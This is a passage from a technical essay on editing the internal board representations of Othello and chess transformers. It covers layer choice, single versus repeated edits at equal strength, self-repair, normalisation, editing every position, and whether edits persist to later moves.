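| Chess, 8 layers (Karvonen) | layer 6, or 7 if the count starts at 0 | layer 5 |
| Chess, 12 layers (Davis and colleagues) | layers 7 and 8 | layers 3–7 |

A probe measures whether a fact is present, but an edit works only if later layers still use that fact. Since layers only add to the residual stream, the board can stay readable long after the model has stopped using it. In the 12-layer chess model, the probe gets 90% of squares right at layer 3 and 94% at layer 12. Yet an edit at layer 3 works well, while one at layer 12 has no later layer to act on.

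Nagar and Tan could read whose turn it was with perfect accuracy from the middle of their tic-tac-toe model, but pushing the vector along the turn direction there didn't change the model's move. The gap also appears in larger language models, where *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) found that the probes best at detecting a concept aren't necessarily the best for steering the model towards it.

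Low probe accuracy is still a useful warning that the edit direction itself is unreliable. Among layers with reasonably accurate probes, accuracy is little help in choosing which to edit. Davis and colleagues recommend the layer where the model first establishes the fact. This fits layer 3 in their own model and layer 5 in the first *MetaOthello* mixture, where the identity of the game becomes readable at the same layer that responds to edits. The recommendation is harder to apply to a board, because no layer is clearly the first to establish it. In their model, probe accuracy climbs from 82% to 95% over six layers, by one to five points at a time. Trying the edit at every layer measures the effect directly and takes only 12 sets of runs in a model of this size.

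## Comparing single and repeated edits at equal strength

Li and colleagues repeated their edits because they expected later layers to undo a single one. Yet in Karvonen's chess model, one edit after layer 5 gave 90% of the improvement from repeated edits. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the edits differed in size as well as number. Karvonen calls it crucial to use a larger scale when editing only one layer, so the single edit may have worked partly because it was stronger.

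### The argument for repetition

Written out in full, the argument of Li and colleagues goes like this:

1. After an edit at the newest position, later layers still take in information from earlier positions.
2. The earlier positions hold the original board.
3. The later layers write the original board back at the edited position.
4. So a single edit won't last long enough to change the prediction.

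Attention makes step 1 possible, and Othello-GPT uses attention to work out the board. This affects late edits less than early ones, because fewer layers follow a late edit.

Step 2 is only roughly true. Because MINE and YOURS swap from one column to the next, a head that copied the labels from column 19 would get the colour of most discs wrong. The earlier columns hold the information the model needs to work out the original board, but not the board itself.

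The evidence for step 3 is thin. In Othello it consists mainly of the one disc that layer 6 flipped back and Baldwin's early board swaps, which mostly reverted. Restoration also doesn't require unedited positions. *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) studied two diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. These models represent how much of the text they have filled in. When the researchers edited this representation at every position at layer 6, the probe readings still drifted back until they were almost normal in the last layers. Presumably the rest of each vector still encoded which tokens were blank, so the model could count them again.

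The conclusion doesn't follow even if the first three steps hold, because an edit only has to last until the layers that use the board have run. After a mid-network edit, that may be two or three layers. Baldwin's swaps after layer 4 lasted that long, even though they replaced the whole board. The problem is real for early edits but smaller than the argument implies for well-placed ones.

### Why repetition might help

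Repeated edits do usually beat single ones in the board-game models, and there are at least three possible reasons:

| Possible reason | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Each new edit corrects what the last layer restored | Probe readings fall back between edits, and repetition wins even at equal total strength |
| Several edits add up to a stronger one | A single edit catches up when it is made large enough |
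| Editing several layers insures against choosing the wrong one | The advantage disappears when the single edit is at the best layer |

Karvonen's settings show how large the difference in strength can be. The best repeated edit to the 8-layer model subtracted a vector of length 1.5 at each of four layers, for a total of 6. The best one for the 16-layer model subtracted a vector of length 2 at every second layer from 5 to 13, for a total of 10. Karvonen found that the best scale generally falls as more layers are edited, which is what we would expect if total strength matters. But Karvonen doesn't report the scale of the single-layer edits. If it was about 6, the single edit came within five points of the repeated one at equal total strength.

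Differences in edit strength could easily account for those five points. When Karvonen searched for a scale separately for each move, the model produced legal moves about 98% of the time, compared with 90–92% with the best fixed scale. The search used the outcome to choose the scale, so 98% is an upper limit, but the gain suggests that tuning the strength can matter more than adding layers.

Good evidence also supports the insurance explanation. In the chess model, moving the single edit by one layer lowered the result by 8 to 12 points. Language models can be just as sensitive to the choice of layer when researchers steer them by adding a vector to change their behaviour. *TopoSteer* (2026) reports that steering a single early layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model made almost no difference, while steering layer 15 improved the result and steering some other layers made it worse than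 no steering.

The drawback of a repeated edit is that it also covers layers where editing does harm. In *First-Order Steering* (2026), steering at all layers instead of one raised the average score for following the intended behaviour from 64.7% to 81.2% in a Qwen model and from 32.0% to 34.3% in a Gemma model, but lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% in a Mistral model.

### A toy calculation

Here is a toy case, with invented numbers. A researcher edits an 8-layer model after layers 4 to 7, and each layer removes 30% of whatever change it receives. One unit added after layer 4 passes through layers 5, 6 and 7, which leaves

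0.7³ = 0.34

If the researcher adds one unit after all four layers, the change after layer 7 is

0.34 + 0.49 + 0.70 + 1 = 2.53

A single edit after layer 4 would need 2.53 / 0.34, or about 7.4 units, to leave as much. The repeated edit uses four.

Much of that 7.4 has nothing to do with restoration, as other removal rates show:

| Removed by each layer | One edit leaves | Four edits leave | Units a single edit needs to match |
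|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 3.44 | 4.7 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 2.53 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 1.88 | 15 |

Even if later layers removed none of an edit, a single edit would have to be four times as large as each of the repeated edits to match their total. Karvonen's remark about scale is therefore not evidence that later layers undo edits.

The change left after layer 7 isn't all that matters, since layers 5 to 7 may use the board too. With a total of four units for each design and 30% removal, the layers receive:

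| Design | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four units after layer 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.96 | 1.37 |
| Four units after layer 5 | 0 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.96 |
| One unit after each of layers 4–7 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.19 | 2.53 |

At equal total strength, the repeated edit changes layer 8 the most, but a single edit after layer 5 changes layers 6 and 7 more. Which design is better depends on where the model uses the board.

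Real layers don't all remove 30% of a change. *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) tracks small changes through a transformer and finds that they last between 1.27 and 6.84 layers, depending on their direction. If these are lengths of exponential decay, each layer removes about 54% of the shortest-lived changes and 14% of the longest-lived. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports that changes grow in the first few layers of a language model, stay level through the middle and shrink near the end. The size of a change in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to its starting size, which supports the toy's use of fractions, but not its use of the same fraction at every layer.

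*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant measurement. In five of seven families of language models, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had added, and scaling up one layer's output increased the next layer's opposing response nearly in proportion. This is an average over directions. The next layer completely cancelled changes in some directions and increased changes in others by about half, so an edit could vanish after one layer or grow. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, and the Othello and chess models here have the same general design as GPT-2, so 30% may well be too high for them.

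### Adding a vector and setting a reading

The toy case assumes that the researcher adds the same vector each time. The researcher could instead set the probe's reading to a fixed value, adding only as much as needed to reach it. If the target is one unit above the original reading, the first edit adds 1 and each of the other three adds 0.3 to replace what the preceding layer removed, for a total of 1.9. That leaves the reading after layer 7 at 1 unit above the original, compared with 2.53 for repeated addition. A single edit after layer 4 would have to add 2.9 units to produce the same reading after layer 7.

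Setting a value at each edited layer, rather than adding to it, gives a cleaner test of whether repetition corrects information that the layers restore. If the layers leave the first edit intact, the three later edits change nothing and repetition has no advantage. Repeated addition makes the change larger even when there is nothing to correct.

Li and colleagues used gradient descent, which is closer to setting a value than adding to it, while Nanda and colleagues added a vector. Both groups repeated their edits and flipped discs about equally well. This suggests that a repeated edit doesn't need to keep growing to work, but it doesn't show whether a single edit of the right size would have been enough.

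A probe reading can also fall because the model has turned the edit into something that the next layer's probe doesn't measure. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes steering vectors trained for single layers of a language model, which performed about equally well at different depths. A few layers after an early edit, the resulting change was almost at right angles to the vectors trained for those later layers. A researcher who measured only along those vectors might have concluded that the edit had disappeared, although it still improved performance. This is less of a worry for Othello-GPT, whose probe directions are similar from layer to layer.

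### Normalisation and the growing residual stream

Two edits of the same length can differ in effective strength. Each layer normalises its input, rescaling the vector to a roughly fixed length, so an edit's effect depends on its size relative to the whole vector. The residual stream vector usually gets longer with depth. An edit of length 1 is 10% of the length of a residual stream vector of length 10, but only 5% of one of length 20.

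This growth can make it look as if later layers are removing the edit. If the stream vector gets 20% longer at each layer, an edit that no layer changes falls to 58% of its original size relative to the stream after three layers. *Relevant and Irrelevant* avoids one form of this problem by comparing the angles between vectors instead of the distances.

Normalisation also makes large edits more disruptive. If an edit is at right angles to the original vector and half as long, normalisation shrinks everything else in the vector to 89% of its usual size. If the edit is twice as long as the original vector, everything else shrinks to 45%. Spreading an edit over several layers avoids this distortion in the first of them, but the additions may accumulate to much the same size by the top layer.

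Edits of the same relative length also aren't equivalent across layers, because some layers respond more than others. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports edits of the same absolute length at six depths of a language model, each pushing the vector towards its value in a clean run. The average improvement was 0.023 at layer 40, 0.465 at layer 54 and 0.417 at layer 56. The effect was about 20 times larger at layer 54 than at layer 40, and if the vector was longer at layer 54, the edit there was also smaller in relative terms.

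### Self-repair

Removing one part of a language model often hurts its performance less than expected, because later parts compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model by replacing the output of one attention layer with its output on unrelated prompts. In the main example, after the attention output in layer 18 was replaced, the attention in layer 20 contributed more to the correct answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely answer, also lowered it less.

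Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, did the same with single attention heads. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, and sometimes the model did better than before the removal. In many layers, normalisation made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, because removing a head tends to shorten the vector and normalisation then scales up what remains.

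Newer work divides the rest into two kinds of response. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) follows a small language model as ten of its heads are removed one by one. Backup heads contribute more, while heads that had been suppressing the answer gradually stop. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that backup components can be indistinguishable from irrelevant ones until the main components are removed. However, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair is mostly opposition that was already present before the edit. In four language models judging whether statements were true, they varied the signal in one or two important neurons. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 responded in proportion to the change, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, perhaps because altering one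 or two neurons barely changes the vector's length.

The toy case assumes that opposition grows in proportion to the size of the edit, but this seems to have a limit. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response levelled off once the change went beyond a full reversal of the signal. Patrawala and colleagues found that correction began to weaken when they more than doubled the previous layer's output, and Rulli and colleagues found that their most extreme edits partly survived to the last layers. A single large edit may therefore keep a larger share of its strength than several small ones, in which case the toy case's figure of 7.4 units would be too high.

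Re-reading earlier tokens differs from self-repair, in which later components change their output because of the edit. When layer 5 re-reads earlier tokens, it adds information about the original board to column 20 whether or not the run was edited. If it adds the same information in both runs, the difference between them stays the same. The edit is then still present in full, but column 20 also contains more information that contradicts it.

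In another toy case, the probe reads −1 for the original board and +1 for the target, and each later layer adds −0.5:

- A single edit of 2 units after layer 4 brings the reading to +1, but by layer 7 it is back at −0.5.
- Resetting the reading to +1 after layers 5, 6 and 7 takes another 0.5 each time, for a total of 3.5 units.
- A single edit of 3.5 units after layer 4 also ends at +1.

When re-reading is the only thing counteracting an edit, a single edit works as well as several with the same total strength, at least as measured by the final reading. When self-repair counteracts it, a single edit needs more total strength than several do to work as well. Re-reading and self-repair overlap in a real model, where an edit can change which earlier tokens a head attends to, but the difference between them is a reason to compare single and repeated edits at equal total strength.

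### A fair comparison

For the 8-layer chess model, a fair comparison could look like this:

- **Strength:** Test each design at several total strengths, for example 1.5, 3, 6 and 12, and report the whole curve. Measure strength both as absolute length and relative to the vector at each layer.
- **Layers:** Test a single edit after every layer and choose the best layer on one set of games, then score it on another. The gap between the best layer and the average layer shows how much insurance is worth.
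- **Method:** Run both designs with addition and with setting, and record the probe reading before every new edit.
- **Direction:** Fit the edit vectors separately for each design. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that vectors trained for one layer were almost at right angles to those trained for use at all layers together, so reusing one set could handicap the other design.

If repeated edits still work better than a single edit at the best layer when the total strength is equal, and the measured change fades between edits, then repetition most likely helps because each new edit restores the change.

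No one appears to have compared single and repeated edits at equal strength in Othello or chess models. The closest experiment is on honesty in language models. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) kept the total length of the steering vectors fixed in two models and divided it among the layers in four ways: evenly, at random, evenly within a band around the best single layer, or along a bell curve. The bell curve did best in both models, so how an edit is spread across layers matters even when its total strength is fixed.

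They chose the single-layer edit's layer and strength by a separate search on a quarter of the data, without holding it to the same total strength as the bell curve. The bell curve did better in six of seven models, but in the Mistral model the single edit scored higher on honesty, 40.7 against 32.9. In two Qwen models the single edit left honesty lower than no steering at all, in one case 24.4 instead of 27.0. A search that allows weak edits should seldom choose settings that do worse than no steering, so the chosen settings probably didn't carry over from the tuning data to the full benchmark. That favours the insurance explanation, but without a single-layer edit at the same total strength, the experiment can't separate the effect of insurance from that of strength.

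## Editing the last position or every position

The example is still the 20-move Othello game, where only the prediction for move 21 matters. A repeated edit overrides information about the original board after it has reached the newest position. Editing the earlier positions as well might prevent that information from getting there.

### Which cells form a cut

A cut is a set of cells that every path from the input to the prediction must pass through. All 20 cells after layer 4 form a cut, because every path starts at an embedding and moves up one row at a time, either staying in its column or shifting right through an attention head.

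The cell at position 20 after layer 4 is not a cut, and adding the cells above it helps less than one might expect:

| Edited cells | Number | Cut? | A path around them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 20 after layer 4 | 1 | no | up column 12, into column 20 at layer 5 |
| Position 20 after layers 4–7 | 4 | no | up column 12, into column 20 at layer 8 |
| Position 20 after layers 4–8 | 5 | yes | none |
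| Position 20 after layer 8 | 1 | yes | none |
| Positions 1–20 after layer 4 | 20 | yes | none |

The repeated edit is a cut, meaning that it blocks every path from the old board to the prediction, only if it includes the last cell. That cell is a cut by itself because the prediction comes from it alone. Editing it is little use to the researcher, though, because no layer remains above it to compute with the new board. A useful cut has to be at a lower layer, where it must include all 20 cells in the row.

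Editing every cell in a cut doesn't necessarily remove the original board either, because later layers may rebuild it from the rest of each vector. Rulli and colleagues edited every cell in a cut in their diffusion models, and the probe readings still drifted back.

Replacing all 20 vectors completely would avoid this, but the result would be uninformative. If a researcher copies in all 20 from another game, the higher layers compute exactly what they would have computed in that game. The model then predicts that game's moves, whether or not the vectors represent the board.

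### The account of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg

In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues define a world model by splitting the network's computation in two, X → Z → Y, where X is the input, Y is the output and Z is everything that passes from the first half to the second. Z contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, maps Z to a simplified state of the world. For a transformer, they take Z to be the vectors of all tokens at one layer. These vectors must come from the residual stream after the layer's output has been added, because otherwise the stream would carry information to the second half that Z doesn't include.

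The Othello experiments of 2022 don't seem to fit this definition, because they edited a column (the last position at several layers) and the definition calls for a row (every position at one layer). Li and colleagues give two answers. First, an edit to Z may change only part of it, just as a probe may ignore every token but the last. On this view, editing only the last position was "an engineering choice". Second, each layer provides its own cut, so editing several layers is an ensemble of partial edits, one at each cut.

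The first answer is right as far as the definition goes. The second describes the procedure fairly, but it also treats the ensemble's success as support for a world model at every layer's cut, which is harder to accept. Repeating the edit may help because it strengthens the effect or because it protects against a badly chosen layer, and neither explanation requires a usable board at every layer.

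Li and colleagues attribute the weaker results of single-layer edits to the positions left unedited. They therefore think someone could probably develop a technique that edits a whole layer at once and has a strong effect.

### Edits to every position so far

No one appears to have published such an edit for a single square of the board. Viégas and Wattenberg, working with Lee in 2026, still edited the last position at every layer. They report almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once, so there is little practical need for a better method. The remaining reason to edit a whole row is to learn how much the other columns matter.

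The closest experiment is in *MetaOthello*. Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained one model on both ordinary Othello and a version with the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. Using vectors from all layers and positions together, they fitted a single rotation of the 512-dimensional space to turn the vectors for an ordinary game into those for its scrambled version. They then gave the model ordinary games, applied the rotation after one layer, and scored its predictions against the scrambled game, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random guessing. The score was −2.9 without the rotation, and close to perfect when they applied it after any one of layers 1 to 7.

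*MetaOthello* doesn't state which positions the researchers rotated, but they describe rotating the residual stream and report a score at every move number, which suggests they rotated every position. If so, editing every position at one layer can work extremely well. They didn't try rotating only the last position, so we don't know whether editing the earlier ones was necessary.

Karvonen also edited every position to change how well a chess model plays, by adding a vector for player skill to an MLP bias term, which applies at every token. On boards that began with 20 random moves, this raised the 16-layer model's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%, and the 8-layer model's from 15.7% to 31.3%. Subtracting the vector instead lowered the rates to 5.9% and 3.6%, respectively.

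Both edits avoid the main difficulty with changing a board, because the same change is right at every token position. A game that uses scrambled names uses them from the first move to the last, and a strong player is strong throughout the game.

A small edit at every position can also add up to more than a large edit at the last position. For example, a strength of 5 at each of 20 tokens totals 100, more than a single edit of strength 40 at the last token.

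### Rewriting the history of one disc

Each column describes the board at its own point in the game. To change the board at position 20 consistently, the researcher has to decide what the earlier boards looked like.

Suppose white places a disc at move 12 and black captures it at move 17, so that it is black at position 20. The edit should make it white. The simplest history in which it is still white is one where move 17 leaves it alone. With black moving first and no passes, the labels are:

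| Position | Next to move | Disc in the real game | Real label | Label if never captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | white | none | EMPTY | EMPTY |
| 12 | black | white | YOURS | YOURS |
| 13 | white | white | MINE | MINE |
| 14 | black | white | YOURS | YOURS |
| 15 | white | white | MINE | MINE |
| 16 | black | white | YOURS | YOURS |
| 17 | white | black | YOURS | **MINE** |
| 18 | black | black | MINE | **YOURS** |
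| 19 | white | black | YOURS | **MINE** |
| 20 | black | black | MINE | **YOURS** |

The edit has to change only positions 17 to 20, and its direction has to alternate from one position to the next. Adding the YOURS direction at all 20 positions would be right at 18 and 20 but wrong at 17 and 19, and it would put a disc on an empty square at the first 11.

After an edit at layer 4, 76 unedited cells can feed into the higher layers. According to the table, only 12 of them, four in each of columns 17 to 19, correspond to boards where this disc is black, which contradicts the target. The boards for columns 12 to 16 match the target, although those columns still contain moves from which the model could compute the capture.

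The new history breaks the rules, because move 17 trapped the disc and a trapped disc must change colour. To keep its colour the same, the researcher would also have to change another disc so that the line was no longer trapped. If move 17 captured only this disc, that second change would make the move illegal. The same problem arises for any disc, because only one sequence of boards fits the list of moves. Column 17 also marks the disc as newly captured, along the FLIPPED direction, so a thorough edit would have to remove that mark too.

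Erasing a disc is worse because it leaves a number of discs that no game of the same length can produce. Othello-GPT has no token for a pass, so every token adds one disc to the four at the start. A board always has 24 discs after 20 moves, and erasing one leaves 23. Lee and colleagues check that their target boards contain no disconnected groups of discs, but a board with 23 discs can pass that check. No legal sequence of moves produces the unreachable boards in the 2022 experiments either.

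Some target boards can be reached legally by different moves. The researcher could look for such a game and write its boards into the 20 columns, but this would probably change many squares. It would then be simpler to run the model on that game and copy its row, which would repeat the uninformative experiment. A whole-row edit therefore has to be small to be useful, but a small edit usually leaves a history that couldn't have happened.

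How much this affects the model is an open question. Cao and colleagues put illegal moves in the input and compared the vectors after layer 5. Linear probes could tell illegal moves from legal ones. A simple measure of how far the vector moves from one position to the next, averaged over four moves on either side, could also do this, but less reliably. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher on this measure than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For illegal moves to an empty square that trap nothing, the figure was 76%. An impossible history may therefore disturb the vectors in ways unrelated to the disc. But these researchers made no edits, and the scores for legal and illegal moves overlapped heavily.

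Last-position edits still work. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, the error rate for erased discs was only 0.02, although every one of those boards had too few discs. One reason may be that editing position 20 alone implies a less strange history than it seems to, in which the disc changed colour on the latest move. White made move 20, and white's captures turn black discs white, so the example edit is the kind of change that move could cause. A white move could not turn a white disc black. The existing test cases would be enough to compare edits in the two directions, and a difference would suggest that the model's use of the new board depends on how the board could have come about.

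### How information moves between positions

Editing every position at a layer is worth the extra effort only if later layers use much of the information at earlier positions. The evidence on whether they do comes mainly from attention patterns.

Some Othello-GPT heads attend only to one player's moves, so they skip every other column. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that some of these heads attend to the moves of the player whose turn it is and others to the opponent's. In layer 2, twice as many attend to the opponent's moves, while in layer 4 about 87% attend to the current player's. The skipping probably has to do with the labels. MINE means the same colour in columns two moves apart, so a head that attends to every second column can copy all the labels as they are or reverse them all.

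The heads also attend to fewer moves in later layers, going from the whole game to just the nearest moves. In layers 5 and 8, a few heads attend only to the last one or two moves. In layers 7 and 8, more than a quarter of the heads attend only to the first move of the game, which can't contain much about the current board. This suggests that, for an edit after layer 4, most of the leak comes from the last few columns, and the researcher could leave the early ones unedited.

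Attention weights show which positions a head attends to, but not what information it copies from them. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) comes closer to showing what is copied. It examines Othello-GPT on a game after eight moves, where white has just captured a disc. To compute the state of the squares around that disc, attention heads combine the board state computed at earlier token positions with the update at the current one. Earlier board states therefore seem to feed into the activations at the last position, at least in the few cases the paper studies.

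Chess models have similar heads. In 2024, Davis and Sukthankar, in *Decoding Chess Mastery*, averaged the attention patterns of an existing 12-layer chess model over the first 20 tokens of 1,000 games. Each move takes two tokens in this model, one for the starting square and one for the destination. Of its 144 heads, 37 had one of four regular patterns:

| What the head attends to | Heads |
|---|---|
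| Complete moves by one of the players | 20 |
| Earlier tokens of one kind, either starting squares or destinations | 7 |
| One player's earlier destinations while choosing a destination, otherwise everything about equally | 7 |
| Earlier tokens of the same kind as the one being chosen | 3 |

Of these 37 heads, 32 are in the first seven layers. By layer 9, applying the unembedding directly to the vector gives scores with a median cosine similarity of 0.92 to the final ones. So this model, too, seems to gather information from other columns fairly early and to have most of its answer ready several layers before the end. However, if a head's attention depends on the pieces on the board, its pattern changes from game to game and averaging across games blurs it out, so the other 107 heads may move just as much information.

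It also matters whether the newest vector reflects the moves that led to a board or only the board itself. Davis and colleagues collected chess games that reached the same board by different moves and compared the final vectors. At every layer, these were more alike than vectors from unrelated boards, by about 0.5 to 1 standard deviations in the early layers and more than 5 in some of the highest. They conclude that the same edit should suit the same board whenever it occurs. If so, the edited vector doesn't need to reflect an invented sequence of moves, which makes last-position editing less odd than the history problem implies. However, the comparison covers only boards that at least ten of 200,000 move sequences reached, so it probably consists mostly of openings. Cao and colleagues also cite earlier work on an Othello model, trained on championship games, that predicted a move after one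 sequence but rejected it after another that led to the same board.

### Edit strength over the course of a game

When an edit covers several positions, the best strength may differ between them. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested this in a 12-layer chess model. At each position in 500 games, they deleted the piece that the model was about to move. They tried 41 strengths, from 0 to twice the length of the layer-normalised vector, and recorded the probability of legal moves on the target board over the first 25 moves.

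The best strength at move x was close to

H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^(−x)

This gives 0.56 at move 1, 0.39 at move 2, 0.33 at move 3 and 0.30 from about move 5 onwards. With a suitable strength, the edits succeeded about 92% of the time. The first move needed a stronger edit than later moves, and too much strength did little harm there. The range of workable strengths became narrow later in the game.

In their 2026 experiments, Davis and colleagues used a strength of 0.5 at token positions 5 to 35, or roughly moves 2 to 9. The formula gives a recommended strength of 0.3 to 0.4 for those positions. A strength that was slightly too high could be one reason they got 0.888 instead of 0.92.

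Davis and Sukthankar suggest that each new token contributes proportionally less to the residual stream, so a smaller edit is enough. They suspect that the workable range narrows because the vector holds finer detail later in the game, which a large edit can overwrite. They tested neither idea. The first fits the formula poorly, because the best strength would keep falling well past move 5 if the newest token's share simply shrank as 1/t. The model may instead predict the first few moves largely from memorised openings, so that an edit to its board has to be unusually strong to change the prediction.

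The flat part of the curve is weak evidence that old information leaking from unedited columns is not a serious obstacle. Later edits don't need more strength, even though the number of tokens grows from about 20 to about 100 between moves 5 and 25. The evidence is weak because a head's attention weights add up to 1 however many columns there are. Davis and Sukthankar also define an edit vector for every layer, and if they applied several in the same run, the repetition may have hidden part of the leak.

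A direct test would edit the disc from the table after layer 4, once in column 20 alone and once in columns 17 to 20 with alternating directions, using the same strength in column 20 both times. The second edit changes four cells, one fewer than the repeated edit of 2022. If the second edit produced clearly fewer errors, that would mean columns 17 to 19 were still supplying the original board during the first.

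## Whether an edit carries over to later tokens

The Othello edits in the earlier sections each aimed at a single prediction. Suppose a researcher edits the model's internal state at token position 20 to change a disc's colour, and the model then predicts move 21. After move 21 is played, the model has to predict move 22 from position 21. Whether it still represents the disc in its new colour there depends on how information passes from one position to the next.

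### The route from one position to the next

Inside a transformer, an edit can reach later tokens only through attention. At position 21, each head in layer 5 computes a query from column 21 and compares it with a key from each of the 21 columns. The better a key matches the query, the more of that column's value vector the head copies. Layer 5 computes these keys and values from the cells after layer 4, so if the researcher edited position 20 after layer 4, the key and value from column 20 carry the edit. The edit also changes the cells above it, which supply altered keys and values to layers 6, 7 and 8.

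Below layer 5, nothing changes at position 21. The first four layers start from the token for move 21 and draw on unedited cells, so they compute the original board, updated by that move. The column's own vector therefore holds the original board, and the new board has to come in through attention, which is the reverse of what happens at position 20.

Leaks and persistence therefore tend to go together. If the later layers copy little board information between columns, a single edit holds at its own position but doesn't carry over to the next one. If they copy a lot, the edit can spread further, but they also copy more of the original information, which can counteract it. In Baldwin (2024), the later layers barely reversed board swaps made mid-network, which suggests that such edits would persist poorly. This isn't certain, because a head could attend much more to the newest column than to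 older ones.

Persistence also depends on the software. Programs that generate text usually store each column's keys and values to avoid computing them again. Keys and values stored while the edit was active stay edited. If the program instead reruns the whole sequence for every token and the researcher has switched the edit off, column 20 goes back to its original vector. A proper test keeps the edit in column 20 and leaves column 21 unedited.

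An edit can also affect later tokens by changing the text a model generates, because each output token becomes part of the input. A language model steered towards anger may write an angry first sentence and then continue in the same tone because of that sentence, even if no trace of the edit remains in its vectors. A researcher can separate this effect from the edit's effect inside the network by giving the same text to an unedited model and comparing the predictions.

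### Networks that pass a state forward

A recurrent network works more like the program most people would write for Othello. It keeps one state, h, and updates it with each token:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), token t)

In a network with a single recurrent layer, the hidden state h(20) is the only record of the first 20 moves. If a researcher changes a disc in h(20), the function f applies move 21 to the changed board, then move 22, and so on. One edit is enough until the hidden state no longer records the disc or a later move recolours it.

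State-space models such as Mamba use an update that is linear in the state. In simplified form:

h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t)

A change δ made at position 20 becomes A(21)δ at position 21 and A(22)A(21)δ at position 22. If each step kept, say, 90% of the change, about 35% would be left after ten tokens. Real models stack many such layers, each with its own state. Editing one layer's state doesn't change the states of the layers below it, which keep passing unedited information upwards, so the edit may not persist even here.

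*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests steering and other methods designed for transformers on two recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV. Most of the methods worked, and using the recurrent state improved some of them. This makes the state a workable place to edit, but the results don't show how long a single change to it would last.

A transformer can't update a board move by move over a whole game, because each step to the next position uses up a layer. After an edit at position 20 and layer 4 of 8, a chain of such updates reaches position 21 at layer 5 and ends at position 24 at layer 8. A head at position 30 can attend directly to position 20, but the model then has only the remaining layers to account for the ten moves since.

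Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how transformers get around this limit in a simpler task, working out the order of objects after a series of swaps. The models learned an algorithm called an associative scan, which combines swaps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so needs far fewer layers than applying the swaps one at a time. Some models first narrowed down the answer using the rearrangement's parity, which is whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps.

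Editing the state at one token in a model like this differs from editing a recurrent state, because the model may compute its answers at later tokens from other groupings of the input. Othello is harder still because the discs that a move captures depend on the board, whereas two swaps always combine into the same rearrangement, whatever order the objects were in.

### Two moves of Othello

Here is an invented stretch of row 3 after 20 moves, with black to move. The researcher wants D3 to be white instead of black. Black then plays F3:

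| Square | Original, before F3 | Target, before F3 | Original, after F3 | Target, after F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | black | black | black | black |
| C3 | white | white | white | **black** |
| D3 | black | **white** | black | black |
| E3 | white | white | black | black |
| F3 | empty | empty | black | black |

At position 20, black moves next, so changing the disc on D3 from black to white means changing its label from MINE to YOURS. Black then plays F3. On the original board, this traps only E3, because D3 is already black. On the target board, it traps E3, D3 and C3 against the black disc on B3. After the move, D3 is black on both boards and needs no edit. The boards now differ on C3, which the researcher would have to change from MINE to YOURS at position 21, where white moves next. Repeating the first edit there would push D3 towards the label it already has and leave C3 wrong.

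If black's move leaves this row unchanged, D3 needs another edit, but in the opposite direction. It is still white on the target board, and white moves next, so its label should be MINE. Adding the YOURS vector a second time would strengthen the original colour.

A second edit therefore needs a new target board, worked out by the rules of Othello, and new labels for the player whose turn it is. With these, a researcher can continue an altered game indefinitely, provided each move is legal on the altered board.

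Without a second edit, C3 comes out right only if column 21 picks up the new colour of D3 from column 20 before it computes what F3 captures. After an edit at layer 4, column 21 can't get the new colour before layer 5. By then its own representation of the board is nearly complete, judging by linear probes that read about 98% of squares correctly at layer 4. An edit in the first two layers would reach column 21 in time, but edits that early often don't last even at their own position.

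So mid-network edits probably persist poorly in Othello-GPT, but no one appears to have measured this. A test would be simple:

1. Edit one disc at position 20 and store the edited keys and values.
2. Play a move 21 that is legal on both boards.
3. Make no further edit, and score the model's prediction for move 22 on the target board after move 21.
4. Compare this score with the scores for no edit at all and for a fresh edit at position 21.

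Step 2 matters because the edited model may well produce a move that is legal only on the target board. Playing it would put an illegal move into the record, and that move could cause any odd predictions afterwards.

### What the board-game studies tested

Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues scored only the prediction made at the edited position, so their low error rates concern one move.

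Karvonen comes closer to testing persistence, because each character of a chess move is a separate token. Suppose white's knights are still on b1 and g1, and the edit deletes the one on g1. "Nc3" is still legal, but "Nf3" isn't. Both begin with N, so N is a legal first character with or without the edit. The edit has to affect the second character, which the model predicts from a new token position. Since the edited 8-layer model produced complete legal moves 90.4% of the time, the edit must have affected those later characters too.

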